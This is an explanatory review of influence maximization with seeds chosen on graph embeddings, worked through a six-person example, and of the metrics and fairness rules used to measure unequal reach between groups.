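# Group disparity in influence maximization when seeds are chosen on graph embeddings

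## What is influence maximization, and how can seeds be chosen on an embedding?

Influence maximization is the problem of choosing a few people in a social network, the seeds, so that a message starting with them spreads along the network's links to as many others as possible. The maximum number of seeds is the budget, k. Pedro Domingos and Matthew Richardson posed the problem in 2001 for marketing, where a firm gives out a few free samples and hopes the recipients will tell others. *FairSNA* (Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy, 2022) describes HIV and suicide prevention campaigns whose staff cannot speak to everyone at risk, so they brief a few community leaders and rely on them to pass the message on. *Adversarial Graph Embeddings for Fair Influence Maximization over Social Networks* (Khajehnejad, Asgharian Rezaei and colleagues, 2020) starts with the examples of a job opening and a loan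 offer, where it also matters who hears, because the message can reach one group much less than another.

### The independent cascade

Most work on the problem uses the independent cascade model. The message spreads in steps, and at the start only the seeds have it. A person who receives it in one step has one chance in the next step to pass it to each neighbour who lacks it. Each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, called the activation probability, regardless of what happened before. Everyone who receives the message keeps it, and the process stops when a step reaches no one new.

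In a network of six people, persons 1, 2 and 3 all know one another. Person 3 also knows person 4, who knows persons 5 and 6, who do not know each other. The activation probability is one half, and person 3 is the only seed. In the first step, person 3 tries to inform persons 1, 2 and 4, and succeeds with 1 and 4. In the second step, person 1 tries person 2 and fails, while person 4 tries persons 5 and 6 and succeeds with 5. Person 5 knows only person 4, who already has the message, so the cascade ends with four of the six people informed.

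Other tosses would have ended differently, so the goal is to maximize the expected number of people who have the message at the end, written σ(S) for a seed set S. If person 3 is the only seed, person 3 has the message with probability 1, person 4 with probability 1/2, and persons 5 and 6 with probability 1/4 each. Persons 1 and 2 each have it with probability 5/8, because it can reach them directly, with probability 1/2, or through each other, with probability 1/4. These probabilities add up to σ({3}) = 3.25. The other values used here are calculated the same way.

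| Seeds | Expected number reached | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.25 | best single seed |
| 4 | 3.125 | |
| 1 (or 2) | 2.875 | |
| 5 (or 6) | 2.31 | worst single seed |
| 3 and 4 | 4.25 | the two best single seeds |
| 3 and 5 | 4.375 | greedy selection |
| 1 and 4 | 4.5 | best pair |

### Why exact solution is hard, and what greedy selection guarantees

Six people form only fifteen pairs, so one can check them all, but ten thousand people and a budget of 40 give about 10^112 possible seed sets. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, proved that the problem is NP-hard. A fast exact method is therefore unlikely to exist, because it would yield fast exact methods for a large family of problems for which none has been found in decades. Their proof uses one of these problems, Set Cover, which asks whether some k sets out of a given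 collection together contain all of n elements. They represent each set and each element as a person, and add a one-way link that never fails from each set to every element in it. Then k seeds can reach n + k people exactly when k sets contain all the elements, so any method that finds the best seeds also solves Set Cover.

Computing σ(S) exactly for a given seed set S is also hard. It is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a hard combinatorial problem. Požar (2026), in *Highly Scalable Influence Maximization*, shows that the problem remains #P-hard even if the cascade must stop after three steps, but is easy if it must stop after two.

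The standard approach is greedy selection, which starts with no seeds and repeatedly adds the person who raises σ most until the budget runs out. In the six-person network, it picks person 3 first. It then picks person 5, who is the worst seed alone but adds 1.125 to σ. Person 4 is nearly as good alone as person 3 but would add only 1.0, because persons 3 and 4 would inform many of the same people.

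What happened to person 4 is an instance of diminishing returns, or submodularity. For any seed sets S ⊆ T and any person v outside T,

$$\sigma(S \cup \{v\}) - \sigma(S) \;\ge\; \sigma(T \cup \{v\}) - \sigma(T).$$

Kempe and colleagues proved this for the independent cascade by tossing all the coins in advance. They kept the links whose toss succeeded and deleted the rest, so the message reaches exactly the people whom some seed can reach along the surviving links. For any one outcome of the tosses, a new seed adds only the people it can reach and the existing seeds cannot, and adding more existing seeds cannot increase their number. Averaging over all outcomes preserves the inequality.

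Greedy selection always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible reach, because σ is submodular and an extra seed never lowers it. At any stage, adding all k members of the best possible seed set would close the whole gap between the current reach and the best reach. Because returns diminish, at least one of those members must close at least 1/k of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. After k rounds, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best reach, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%. In the small example, greedy selection achieves 97% of the best reach. In practice, one has to estimate σ by simulation, which weakens the guarantee by an arbitrarily small amount.

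Kempe and colleagues compared greedy selection with two simpler methods on a co-authorship network of 10,748 physicists. One method chose the physicists with the most connections, and the other chose those with the shortest average distance to everyone else. Under the linear threshold model, a related model of spread, greedy seeds reached about 18% more people than the best-connected physicists and over 40% more than those chosen by distance. Under the independent cascade with an activation probability of 10%, even random seeds did better than both simpler methods once more than twelve seeds were chosen. The best-connected physicists were close together in the network, so after one of them had informed nearly a quarter of it, the others reached few new people. Good seeds therefore need to be spread out as well as individually well placed, which is the reason for choosing them by clustering.

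Greedy selection was slow in its original form because Kempe and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated cascades for every candidate set they scored, and each round has many candidates. Later methods are much faster. Reverse-reachability sampling, for example, picks a random person, tosses the coins, and traces backwards to find everyone who could have got the message to that person. Repeating this gives many sets of people. The share of these sets that contain at least one seed, times the number of people in the network, is an unbiased estimate of the reach, and the same samples can be used for every candidate. IMM, a widely used algorithm of this kind from 2015, has essentially the same guarantee as greedy selection.

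### Turning people into points

An embedding represents each node as a list of d numbers, a point in d-dimensional space, so that nodes in similar positions in the network get similar lists. Research on group disparity repeatedly uses two methods of learning embeddings.

The autoencoder's input is the adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for each person and a 1 wherever two people are linked. Each person's row lists their neighbours. One neural network compresses the row into a short list of numbers, and a second is trained with it to reconstruct the row from that list as accurately as possible. The short list becomes the person's embedding. Because it can't hold every detail of the row, people with similar neighbours tend to get similar embeddings, whether or not they are linked to each other. Khajehnejad and colleagues used this construction in 2020.

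DeepWalk learns from random walks instead. Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena (2014), in *DeepWalk*, borrowed a technique for learning the meanings of words, Skip-gram, which gives each word a vector from which one can predict the words around it. In place of sentences they used short walks: start at a node, step to a random neighbour, and continue for a fixed length, with several walks from every node. Training then picks the vectors Φ that minimize

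$$-\log \Pr\big(v_{i-w},\dots,v_{i-1},v_{i+1},\dots,v_{i+w} \mid \Phi(v_i)\big),$$

summed over all positions i in all walks, where w is the number of steps that count as "around". Nodes that keep turning up in the same company acquire similar vectors.

*node2vec* (Grover and Leskovec, 2016) trains the embedding as DeepWalk does but changes the random walk. After the walk moves from node t to node v, each neighbour x of v gets a weight of 1/p if x is t itself, 1 if x is also a neighbour of t, and 1/q if x is two links away from t. If links differ in strength, this weight is multiplied by the strength of the link between v and x. The walk then moves to a neighbour with probability proportional to its weight. A small p makes the walk more likely to return to t, and a small q makes it more likely to move farther from t. DeepWalk is the case p = q = 1.

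The choice of q changes which nodes count as similar. Grover and Leskovec embedded a network of the 77 characters of *Les Misérables*, with links between characters who appear together, and clustered the points. At q = 0.5, the clusters were communities of characters from the same sub-plot. At q = 2, the clusters reflected roles, with characters who bridge sub-plots in one cluster and most characters at the margins in another. This matters when seeds are taken from cluster centres, because the centre of a community can plausibly inform that community, while the centre of a cluster of marginal characters is only a typical marginal character.

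### Reading seeds off the embedding

The simplest procedure, k-means, divides the points into clusters so as to minimize the total squared distance from the points to their cluster's average. The average is rarely anyone's position, so the seeds are the people nearest to it. Khajehnejad and colleagues chose seeds this way in their experiments, using four clusters because they found that this number gave the most even spread.

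With k-medoids the centre has to be a real node. Khajehnejad, Khajehnejad and colleagues (2021), in *CrossWalk*, chose the seed set

$$S^{*} \in \arg\min_{S \subseteq V,\; |S| \le k} \;\sum_{i \in V} \; \min_{j \in S} \;\lVert \Phi_i - \Phi_j \rVert_2 ,$$

where V is the set of all nodes and Φ_i is the point of node i. In words: choose k people so that everyone's distance to the nearest of them, added up, is as small as possible. The usual algorithm starts from k random nodes, assigns every node to its nearest medoid, moves each medoid to the most central member of its cluster, and repeats for as long as the total falls. It may stop at a solution that is good only locally.

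The six-person network is small enough to use each person's raw adjacency row as their point, without compression. Persons 5 and 6 have identical rows, so their points coincide. Person 3 is grouped with them because all three know person 4, and person 4 is grouped with 1 and 2 because all three know person 3. The clusters therefore split the circle of friends 1, 2 and 3. The formula is smallest for persons 1 and 5, and replacing 1 with 2 or 5 with 6 gives a tie. This pair's expected reach is 4.36, compared with 4.375 for greedy selection and 4.5 for the best pair, which is a good result for a calculation that does not simulate how messages spread. But the formula does not include the activation probability, so it gives the same pair whether that probability is 0.01 or 0.9.

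The use of embeddings to choose seeds is usually traced to Keikha, Rahgozar and colleagues (2020), who believed they were the first to apply network embedding to influence maximization, in *Influence maximization across heterogeneous interconnected networks based on deep learning*. *CrossWalk*, by Khajehnejad and colleagues, describes the 2020 method as k-means on the embedding, but Keikha and colleagues say they measure how closely any two users' vectors are related and pick the users related to the most others. They also report a proof that their algorithm is monotone and submodular, and conclude that it guarantees an optimal solution. This seems too strong, because submodularity guarantees only 1 − 1/e of the best value of whatever score the algorithm maximizes, and the score here is based on relatedness between vectors rather than the expected reach of a cascade.

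### What the embedding gains and loses

An embedding can be reused after it has been learned. Perozzi and colleagues designed DeepWalk so that a single embedding, learned without reference to any task, could serve many, and the *CrossWalk* experiments use the same kind of embedding to choose seeds, classify people and predict missing links. If the seed budget changes, only the clustering has to be repeated. Choosing seeds by clustering is also faster, at least compared with the greedy selection of 2003, because it needs no simulated cascades.

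Seeds chosen on an ordinary embedding seem to reach about as many people as greedy seeds. They did so in most cases in the 2020 and 2021 experiments, though the networks were small, the largest being a part of Twitter with 3,560 users. Speed alone is no longer much of a reason to choose seeds on an embedding, because greedy selection is practical on networks of that size and other fast methods exist for large ones. Požar tested methods that approximate the cascade with a few rounds of arithmetic along the links, on networks of up to 2.39 million nodes. One of them had a median shortfall of 0.644% against the best method that finished, and the crudest chose its seeds in under a second. By comparison, Grover and Leskovec estimated in 2016 that embedding a network of millions of nodes would take a few hours.

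Choosing medoids as seeds gives no guarantee on how far they may fall below the best seed set, because the distances that k-medoids minimizes have no fixed relation to σ. The clustering causes this, and other ways of choosing seeds on an embedding can keep a guarantee. *Multi-task Learning for Influence Estimation and Maximization* (2019) presents an embedding learned from records of past cascades, in which a product of two people's vectors gives the probability that one influences the other. Greedy selection on those probabilities keeps the factor 1 − 1/e, but the guarantee applies to the reach that the embedding predicts.

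### Learned seed selection in 2025 and 2026

Clustering an embedding is a small part of the broad field of choosing seeds by machine learning. *SP-GCRL* (2026), which concerns networks with missing links, divides recent work into agents that learn to pick seeds through rewards from simulated cascades, and graph neural networks that predict each node's influence. Learned methods have done poorly against conventional algorithms. In *A Benchmark Study of Deep-RL Methods for Maximum Coverage Problems over Graphs* (2024), IMM remained the most effective method, and simple rules that count a person's neighbours and discount those near existing seeds beat the learned methods in most cases. Požar left learned methods out of the main benchmark in November 2026, partly because it is unclear how to account for their training, and could not reproduce the reported performance of DeepIM, a well-known learned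 method from 2023 that shares its name with an earlier method by Keikha and colleagues.

Two recent results look better, with qualifications. *Graph Neural Networks for Influence Maximization in Social Networks* (Ahmadi, Shirazi and Bahrak, 2026) trains a network that finds seeds up to 55 times faster than general-purpose search methods. But the network looks for the smallest set of people such that everyone else knows at least one of them, a task with no activation probability and no cascade beyond the first step. In *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (Alagharu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), an AI coding agent wrote selection algorithms and scored them on a learned simulator of the spread. Across eight network tasks, the resulting algorithms matched or beat the strongest baseline in 138 of 141 settings. This method uses learning to predict the cascade,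 which clustering an embedding leaves out.

### Networks with groups

To study how a message moves between groups, researchers need networks whose group structure they control, and they mostly use stochastic block graphs. To build one, they divide the nodes into groups and link each pair of nodes independently, with a probability that depends on the two nodes' groups. Setting the probability higher within groups than between them imitates homophily, the tendency of people to form links with others like themselves. Homophily is well documented, and it can be stronger in one group than in another. Saxena and colleagues cite Instagram data in which men showed much more of it than women.

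A typical graph from *CrossWalk* has groups of 350 and 150 people, with a link probability of 0.025 within each group and 0.001 between them. Although the within-group probability is the same, a member of the larger group can expect about nine links and a member of the smaller group about four, because the larger group has more people to link to. The activation probability is 0.03, so a member of the larger group passes the message on to about 0.25 people on average. Cascades therefore die out quickly, and with 40 seeds among 500 people, the seeds themselves make up a good part of the total reach, which leaves less room for selection methods to differ.

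Khajehnejad and colleagues report the same group sizes and probabilities for their 2020 experiments, but their link counts don't match them. Those sizes and probabilities would give about 1,527 links inside the larger group, 279 inside the smaller and 53 between them, but the paper reports 2,843, 134 and 129. These differences are too large to be due to chance. If the counts are right, the smaller group was about a quarter as densely linked as the larger one, and the graph was much more unequal than its description suggests.

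## How is uneven spread between groups measured?

Every measure of uneven spread starts from the reach of a group, the expected share of its members who receive the message. For a group $V_i$ and a seed set S, it is

$$r_i(S) = \frac{1}{|V_i|}\sum_{v \in V_i} \Pr(v \text{ receives the message} \mid S).$$

The expected total σ(S) is the sum of $|V_i|\,r_i(S)$ over all groups. A group with 5% of the members can therefore add at most 5% of the network to the total, so seeds chosen for the total alone can miss almost all of that group with little reduction in the total.

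Suppose the six-person network of the previous section is split into two groups. Persons 1, 2 and 3, who all know one another, form the triangle group. Persons 4, 5 and 6, where 4 knows the other two, form the chain group. The activation probability is again one half. The pair of seeds with the largest total spread, persons 1 and 4, gives the triangle group a reach of 83% and the chain group 67%. Greedy selection picks persons 3 and 5, which gives a smaller total but also a smaller gap, with reaches of 75% and 71%.

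### Differences, variances and ratios

For two groups, the simplest measure is the difference |r₁ − r₂|, which is 0.17 for persons 1 and 4 and 0.04 for persons 3 and 5. Researchers extend it to more groups in two ways, according to a survey by Dong, Ma and colleagues (2022), *Fairness in Graph Mining*. One is to take the largest difference between any two groups, as Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues (2020) do in *Fair Influence Maximization*. The other is to take the variance of the groups' reaches, which Khajehnejad and colleagues use in *CrossWalk*:

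$$\text{disparity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - \bar r)^2,$$

where n is the number of groups and r̄ is the plain average of their reaches, in which a small group counts as much as a large one.

For two groups, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference, so a gap of ten percentage points gives a variance of only 0.0025. The gap is twice the square root of the variance. With more groups, the variance and the largest difference can rank outcomes in opposite orders. Four groups with reaches of 10%, 20%, 20% and 30% have a largest difference of 0.20 and a variance of 0.0050. Reaches of 11%, 11%, 29% and 29% have a smaller largest difference, 0.18, but a larger variance, 0.0081.

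Feng, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Influence Maximization with Fairness at Scale*, use a relative measure instead. They divide the standard deviation s of the reaches by their average, which gives the coefficient of variation (CV), and then turn it into a score that equals 1 when all reaches are equal:

$$CV = \frac{s}{\bar r}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{CV}}.$$

For two groups, the CV is |r₁ − r₂| / (r₁ + r₂), so it depends only on the ratio of the two reaches.

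| Measure | Reaches of 10% and 20% | Reaches of 1% and 4% | Fairer by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1% and 4% |
| Variance | 0.0025 | 0.0002 | 1% and 4% |
| CV | 0.33 | 0.60 | 10% and 20% |
| Score | 0.83 | 0.71 | 10% and 20% |
| Lowest reach | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10% and 20% |

Reaches of 1% and 4% are fairer by the difference, because only three points separate the groups, but less fair by the CV, because one group has four times the other's reach instead of twice. A method that halves every group's reach also halves the difference and cuts the variance to a quarter, but leaves the CV unchanged. When a remedy is tested, a lower variance is therefore weak evidence of a fairer spread unless the total reach stayed about as high.

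Health researchers have the same problem, and Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, note that absolute and relative gaps can move in opposite directions when a disease becomes more or less common in both populations. *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* compares 16 measures on vaccination data from 92 countries. The results were more similar than different, but relative measures were more sensitive to small numbers, because a small denominator turns a small change into a large ratio. According to *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, reviews of the subject typically recommend reporting both absolute and relative measures.

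Relative measures also depend on which outcome one counts, as *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* explains for the presence and absence of disease. If one counts the people the message misses, reaches of 10% and 20% become 90% and 80% missed, with a CV of 0.06. Reaches of 1% and 4% become 99% and 96% missed, with a CV of 0.02. By the CV, reaches of 1% and 4% now look more equal than reaches of 10% and 20%, although the reaches themselves have not changed. The difference and the variance are the same whether one counts people reached or people missed.

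The lowest possible score depends on the number of groups. The CV is largest, at √(n − 1), when the message reaches only one of the n groups. The minimum score is therefore 2/(1 + e^√(n−1)), which is 0.54 for two groups, 0.39 for three and 0.09 for ten. In a footnote, Feng and colleagues give the minimum as √(n − 1)/n, which is 0.50 for two groups and 0.47 for three. This is a valid, though loose, lower bound for two groups but is wrong for three. Their expression is the standard deviation when one group has a reach of 1 and the others have 0, before division by the average. Because the minimum differs, scores cannot be compared across attributes with different numbers of categories. For example, a score of 0.6 is close to the worst possible for two genders but far from it for ten regions.

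### Rules for a fair outcome

A fairness rule turns these numbers into a goal or a requirement. Farnadi, Babaki and Gendreau (2020) list four rules for groups: maximin, equity, diversity and equality. Later papers often use the same names. The first three rules concern reach, while equality concerns who gets the seeds.

**Maximin** means choosing the seed set that makes the lowest reach as high as possible:

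$$\max_{|S| \le k} \; \min_i \; r_i(S).$$

Tsang, Wilder and colleagues proposed this rule for groups in *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization* (2019). They modelled it on the legal idea of disparate impact, under which a policy is unfair to a group if its success rate is substantially worse than other groups'. If several seed sets tie, they choose the one with the largest total. *Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint* (2025) calls the rule widely adopted. In the six-person network, the rule selects either persons 3 and 5 or persons 3 and 6, because every other pair leaves one group with a reach of 67% or less.

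Maximin does not necessarily close the gap between groups. Becker, D'Angelo and Ghobadi (2023), in *On the Cost of Demographic Parity in Influence Maximization*, point out that under maximin, reaching 50% of one group and 100% of the other is better than reaching 49.9% of both. Feng and colleagues, and Chowdhary, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024) in *Fairness in Social Influence Maximization via Optimal Transport*, are therefore wrong to describe the goal of maximin as minimizing this gap.

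**Demographic parity**, also called equity, requires every group to have the same reach. A looser version allows a tolerance δ:

$$|r_i(S) - r_j(S)| \le \delta \quad \text{for all groups } i, j.$$

The name alone is not a safe guide, because some papers use "demographic parity" for maximin, as Becker and colleagues note.

Often, no single seed set achieves exact parity. In the six-person network, no single person or pair gives the two groups exactly the same reach, so with a budget of two, the only way to satisfy exact parity is to choose no seeds. Becker and colleagues instead allow a lottery over seed sets and require parity only on average. For example, choosing persons 3 and 5 with probability 11/12 and persons 4 and 5 with probability 1/12 gives each group an expected reach of 71.9%.

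**The diversity rule** compares each group with what it could do alone. Tsang and colleagues give group i its proportional share of the seeds, rounded up, and delete everyone outside the group from the network. The group's reach in the full network must be at least the best it could achieve in that smaller one:

$$|V_i|\, r_i(S) \;\ge\; \max_{T \subseteq V_i,\; |T| = k_i} \sigma_{G[V_i]}(T), \qquad k_i = \left\lceil k\,\frac{|V_i|}{|V|} \right\rceil,$$

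where G[V_i] is the network that contains only group i. The idea comes from game theory, where a bargain is stable if no party would gain by walking away with its own resources.

In the six-person network, each group's share is one seed. With that seed, the triangle group could reach 75% of its members on its own, and the chain group 67%. Choosing persons 1 and 4 as seeds therefore satisfies the diversity rule, despite the 17-point gap. The rule guarantees little to a sparsely linked group, because such a group can reach few of its members on its own. Tsang and colleagues accept this and say that a small, well-connected group may have a better claim than a large, sparse one. Rahmattalabi and colleagues object that the rule does nothing to reduce inequality as such.

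**Welfare functions** replace the choice of a single rule with a dial. Rahmattalabi and colleagues choose the seeds that maximize

$$W_\alpha(S) = \sum_i |V_i|\, \frac{r_i(S)^{\alpha}}{\alpha} \quad (\alpha < 1,\ \alpha \neq 0), \qquad W_0(S) = \sum_i |V_i| \log r_i(S).$$

At α = 1 the formula would give the ordinary total. As α falls, an extra point of reach counts for more in a group that has little. As α approaches minus infinity, the rule becomes maximin, with ties settled by the next-worst-off group. Mild aversion to inequality may not change which seeds are best. In the six-person network, persons 1 and 4 remain the best pair until α falls to about −4, when persons 3 and 5 become the better choice.

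Rahmattalabi and colleagues also tested the rules against six principles. Under one of these, gap reduction, a new seed set should count as better if it moves a single seed from one group to another and narrows the largest gap without lowering the total. They proved that no welfare function that satisfies the other five principles can satisfy this one on every network. The conflict arises because a seed placed to help one group also spreads the message to others through links between groups, so maximizing a welfare function designed to reduce inequality can widen the largest gap. The conflict disappears when there are no links between groups.

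### Equal shares of seeds

The rule that Farnadi and colleagues call equality requires each group to have the same share of its members among the seeds:

$$\frac{|S \cap V_i|}{|V_i|} = \frac{|S \cap V_j|}{|V_j|} \quad \text{for all groups } i, j.$$

Feng and colleagues describe equality as giving each group the same number of seeds. Unless the groups are the same size, this differs from choosing the same share of each group as seeds. With 40 seeds for groups of 350 and 150 people, equal shares mean 28 and 12 seeds, while equal numbers mean 20 each.

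Neither version ensures equal reach. In the six-person network, both persons 1 and 4 and persons 3 and 5 give each group one seed for three people, but the gaps in reach are 17 and 4 points. Du, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization*, calculate how large the leftover gap is in a simplified model. Each seed gains a fixed benefit, and everyone gains γ for each neighbour who is a seed. The benefit does not travel further, so this is not a cascade. In a stochastic block graph with two groups of m people, link probabilities p₁ > p₂ within the groups and the same share π of seeds in each, the expected gap in average benefit is

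$$\gamma\,(m-1)\,(p_1 - p_2)\,\pi,$$

provided that the choice of seeds does not depend on the links.

In the graphs Du and colleagues use to compare methods, m is 500 and the two probabilities differ by 0.04, so members of the denser group have about 20 more neighbours in their own group. If 10% of people are seeds, about two of those extra neighbours are seeds. Closing the gap usually requires giving the sparser group a larger share of seeds, though strong enough links between the groups can reverse this. The result also depends on how people respond to their neighbours. If the benefit depends on the share of a person's neighbours who are seeds, rather than the number, and both groups have the same share of seeds, the only expected gap comes from people with no neighbours.

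Equal seed shares and equal average benefits can be incompatible. Du and colleagues construct a network with two groups of three people, where one group is a triangle and the other is a linked pair plus one isolated person. In their model, only choosing no seeds equalizes both measures. Whether a campaign is fair can therefore depend on whether being a seed is the benefit, as with a free product, or only a means of spreading the message.

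### Runs that reach only one group

All the measures of reach so far use expected values, but a cascade happens only once. Chowdhary and colleagues describe a message that reaches everyone in one group and nobody in the other in half of all runs, and does the reverse in the other half. Each group has an expected reach of 50%, so the difference, the variance and the CV are all zero, even though every run is as unequal as possible.

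Their answer is a measure based on the joint distribution, meaning the probability of each combination of outcomes for the two groups. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of the two groups that receive the message in one run. Mutual fairness is

$$1 - \mathbb{E}\,|x_1 - x_2|,$$

which averages the gap over runs instead of taking the gap between averages. The derivation uses optimal transport, a theory of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Each run is a point in a square with x₁ and x₂ as its sides, and runs with equal shares lie on the diagonal. Moving a point along the diagonal is free, and moving it towards the diagonal costs the distance moved. The cheapest way to make all runs equal then reduces to the simple average above.

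Chowdhary and colleagues illustrate mutual fairness with two cases in which each group has a 50% chance that everyone in it gets the message and a 50% chance that no one does. If the groups always succeed or fail together, mutual fairness is 1. If they succeed or fail independently, exactly one group misses out in half of all runs, and mutual fairness is 0.5. The two cases look the same when each group is considered separately.

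The average gap is never smaller than the gap between the averages, and it can be much larger. With persons 3 and 5 as seeds in the six-person network, the expected reaches differ by 4 points, but the shares in a single run differ by 29 points on average. With persons 1 and 4, the expected reaches differ by 17 points, and the average gap is also 29. Both pairs therefore have a mutual fairness of 0.71, although persons 3 and 5 look much fairer by expected reach. Chance has a large effect in this network because each person is a third of a group.

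The choice of measure can also matter in larger networks. Chowdhary and colleagues simulated 1,000 cascades on each of several real networks. One network contains 1,281 physics papers from two subfields, and only 5.6% of its citation links connect the two. When a greedy method designed to equalize expected reach chose six seeds and the activation probability was 0.3, many runs reached almost no papers in one subfield. In a village network of 90 people, grouped by mother tongue, raising the activation probability from 0 towards 0.5 made expected reach somewhat more equal, but mutual fairness fell sharply. In dense networks with many links between groups, both measures gave high scores because runs varied little or the groups' reach rose and fell together.

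Like the difference, mutual fairness can be misleadingly good when reach is low, and a message that reaches nobody scores a perfect 1. On a friendship network of 133 high-school students with an activation probability of 0.01, every selection method reached about 8% of students and scored at least 0.91. Choosing the best-connected students as seeds gave the lowest score. That score corresponds to an average gap of 9 percentage points between genders, which would mean reaching about 12.5% of one and 3.5% of the other if the same gender were ahead in every run.

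To deal with this, Chowdhary and colleagues add a penalty for low reach and call the result β-fairness:

$$1 - \frac{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[g] + (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}[h]}{\max(1,\; 2(1-\beta))},$$

where g is the gap between x₁ and x₂ in a single run, and h = (1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂) adds up the shares of the two groups that the message misses.

At β = 1 the measure is mutual fairness, and at β = 0.5 a message that reaches nobody scores 0. At β = 0 it becomes ordinary influence maximization only if the groups are the same size, because it averages the two groups' reaches without weighting them by size. The paper states this equivalence without the equal-size condition.

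### Should equal reach be the goal?

Becker and colleagues argue for parity because it lets a planner fix the permitted inequality in advance, whereas under maximin the planner learns how unequal the outcome is only after the algorithm has run. Parity is also more appealing when people compete for what the message offers. If a job has one opening, telling more people in the better-informed group lowers the chances of everyone else who applies, so a smaller gap can be worth some loss of total reach. This argument doesn't apply to information about HIV prevention, which one person can use without leaving less for others.

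The main objection to exact parity is that a planner can achieve it by lowering every group's reach, which philosophers call levelling down. Reaches of 0.499 for both groups satisfy exact parity and reaches of 0.5 and 1 do not, although both groups are better off with 0.5 and 1. Rahmattalabi and colleagues treat this as a failure of monotonicity, the principle that an outcome is better if it is better for some groups and worse for none. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) make the same objection to machine learning in general in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that the field measures fairness only as equality because equality is easy to compute, and that its methods often harm the better-off group without helping anyone.

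Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses to the better-off group that are not needed to improve the worse-off group's position, so their objection applies only to some ways of equalizing reach. If a planner with a fixed budget moves a seed from a well-connected group to a poorly connected one, the first group loses reach so that the second can gain it. Leaving seeds unused, or deliberately picking poor seeds in the better-off group, is levelling down in their sense. Comparing each group's reach before and after the change distinguishes these cases, which a difference or variance alone cannot do.

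Tsang and colleagues warn that if a group is very poorly connected, maximin requires devoting many seeds to it even when each adds little. Parity can have the same effect. The price of fairness measures the loss of total reach. Tsang and colleagues define it as the highest possible total divided by the highest total that satisfies the fairness rule, while Rahmattalabi and colleagues define it as the percentage of the highest possible total that is lost. In the six-person network, maximin lowers the total from 4.5 to 4.375, so the price is 1.03 by the first definition and 2.8% by the second.

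Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace parity with minimum acceptable rates for every group. In seed selection, a planner might require a reach of at least 10% in each group and then maximize the total. Reaches of 10% and 20% would pass and reaches of 1% and 4% would fail, regardless of the gap between the groups. Unlike maximin, this rule stops favoring the worst-off group once it reaches the minimum. But the planner has to justify the minimum, for example by how many people in a group must know about a clinic before it is much use to them. In a sparse network with a small budget, there may also be no seed set that achieves the minimum.

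## Why do seeds chosen on an ordinary embedding reach some groups less?

An ordinary embedding is trained only on the links, without information about groups, but seeds chosen on it can still reach one group much less than another. The likely explanation is that people link mostly within their own group, which puts the groups in different parts of the embedding. Clustering would then place most of the seeds in the larger group, and most cascades would die out before crossing to the smaller one. Published experiments show this separation and the unequal reach, but there is less direct evidence about where the seeds fall.

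### The 2020 experiments

In 2020, Khajehnejad and colleagues compared seeds chosen on an ordinary autoencoder embedding with greedy seeds on two networks. The first was a Facebook friendship network of students at Rice University, where they used an activation probability of 0.01. The groups were 97 students aged 18 or 19 and 344 aged 20, and older students were left out. The second was the stochastic block graph described earlier, which has groups of 150 and 350 people. Its link probability is 0.025 within a group and 0.001 between groups.

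On each network, both the embedding seeds and the greedy seeds reached a larger share of the larger group, as the charts of each group's reach show. Khajehnejad and colleagues also point out that most of the people reached were in the larger group. This is weaker evidence, because it would be true even if the seeds reached the same share of each group. The larger group contains 78% of the Rice students and 70% of the people in the synthetic graph. Greedy selection uses no embedding, so embeddings cannot be the only cause of the bias.

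Ali, Babaei and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Time-Critical Influence Maximization in Social Networks*, had already found a large gap for greedy seeds on a synthetic graph with the same group sizes and link probabilities. With 30 seeds and an activation probability of 0.05, the message reached 30% of the larger group and 2% of the smaller one. Two percent of the smaller group's 150 members is three people, and seeds count as reached, so at most three of the 30 seeds could have been in that group. Allocating seeds in proportion to group size would have put nine there.

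The link counts reported for the 2019 graph, like those for the 2020 graph, do not fit the graph's probabilities. Ali and colleagues report 514 links in the smaller group, 2,965 in the larger and 127 between them, roughly twice what the probabilities imply. A program that goes through every pair twice, giving each pair two chances of a link, would produce roughly these counts. It would also roughly explain two of the three 2020 counts, but it would produce about four times the 134 links reported for the smaller group. These mismatches affect how much of the disparity to attribute to link density.

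### How the groups end up apart

An autoencoder gives similar points to people with similar neighbours. In a graph built with the stated probabilities, two members of the larger group share 0.22 neighbours on average, two members of the smaller group share 0.09, and two people from different groups share 0.012. Most pairs share none, but across hundreds of people the group boundary is the strongest pattern in the adjacency matrix, so an autoencoder that must compress each row into a few numbers will tend to preserve it. Khajehnejad and colleagues plotted the embedding of a large synthetic graph and found the two groups in separate regions.

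DeepWalk separates the groups for a similar reason. A random walk in the same graph leaves the larger group about once in 59 steps and the smaller group about once in 12. Members of the two groups therefore rarely appear near each other in the walks, so training does little to make their vectors similar. *CrossWalk* (Khajehnejad and colleagues) includes a plot of DeepWalk vectors in which the groups are also separated. *Fairwalk* (Rahman, Surma and colleagues, 2019) found bias in node2vec embeddings of two real networks, but used the embeddings to recommend friends, not to choose seeds.

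Homophily can also leave a minority with fewer links. *Visibility of minorities in social networks* (2017) cites a study of school friendships in which Asian and Black students' bias towards their own race was more than seven times as high as White students'. It then models a growing network in which newcomers prefer people who are like them and people who already have many links. When homophily is strong, members of the majority end up with more links than their numbers would predict. When people prefer to link to the other group, the minority has the advantage. A later paper on the same model, *Minorities in networks and algorithms* (2022), adds that at intermediate levels of homophily even minority newcomers tend to link to the majority, because its members are already better connected.

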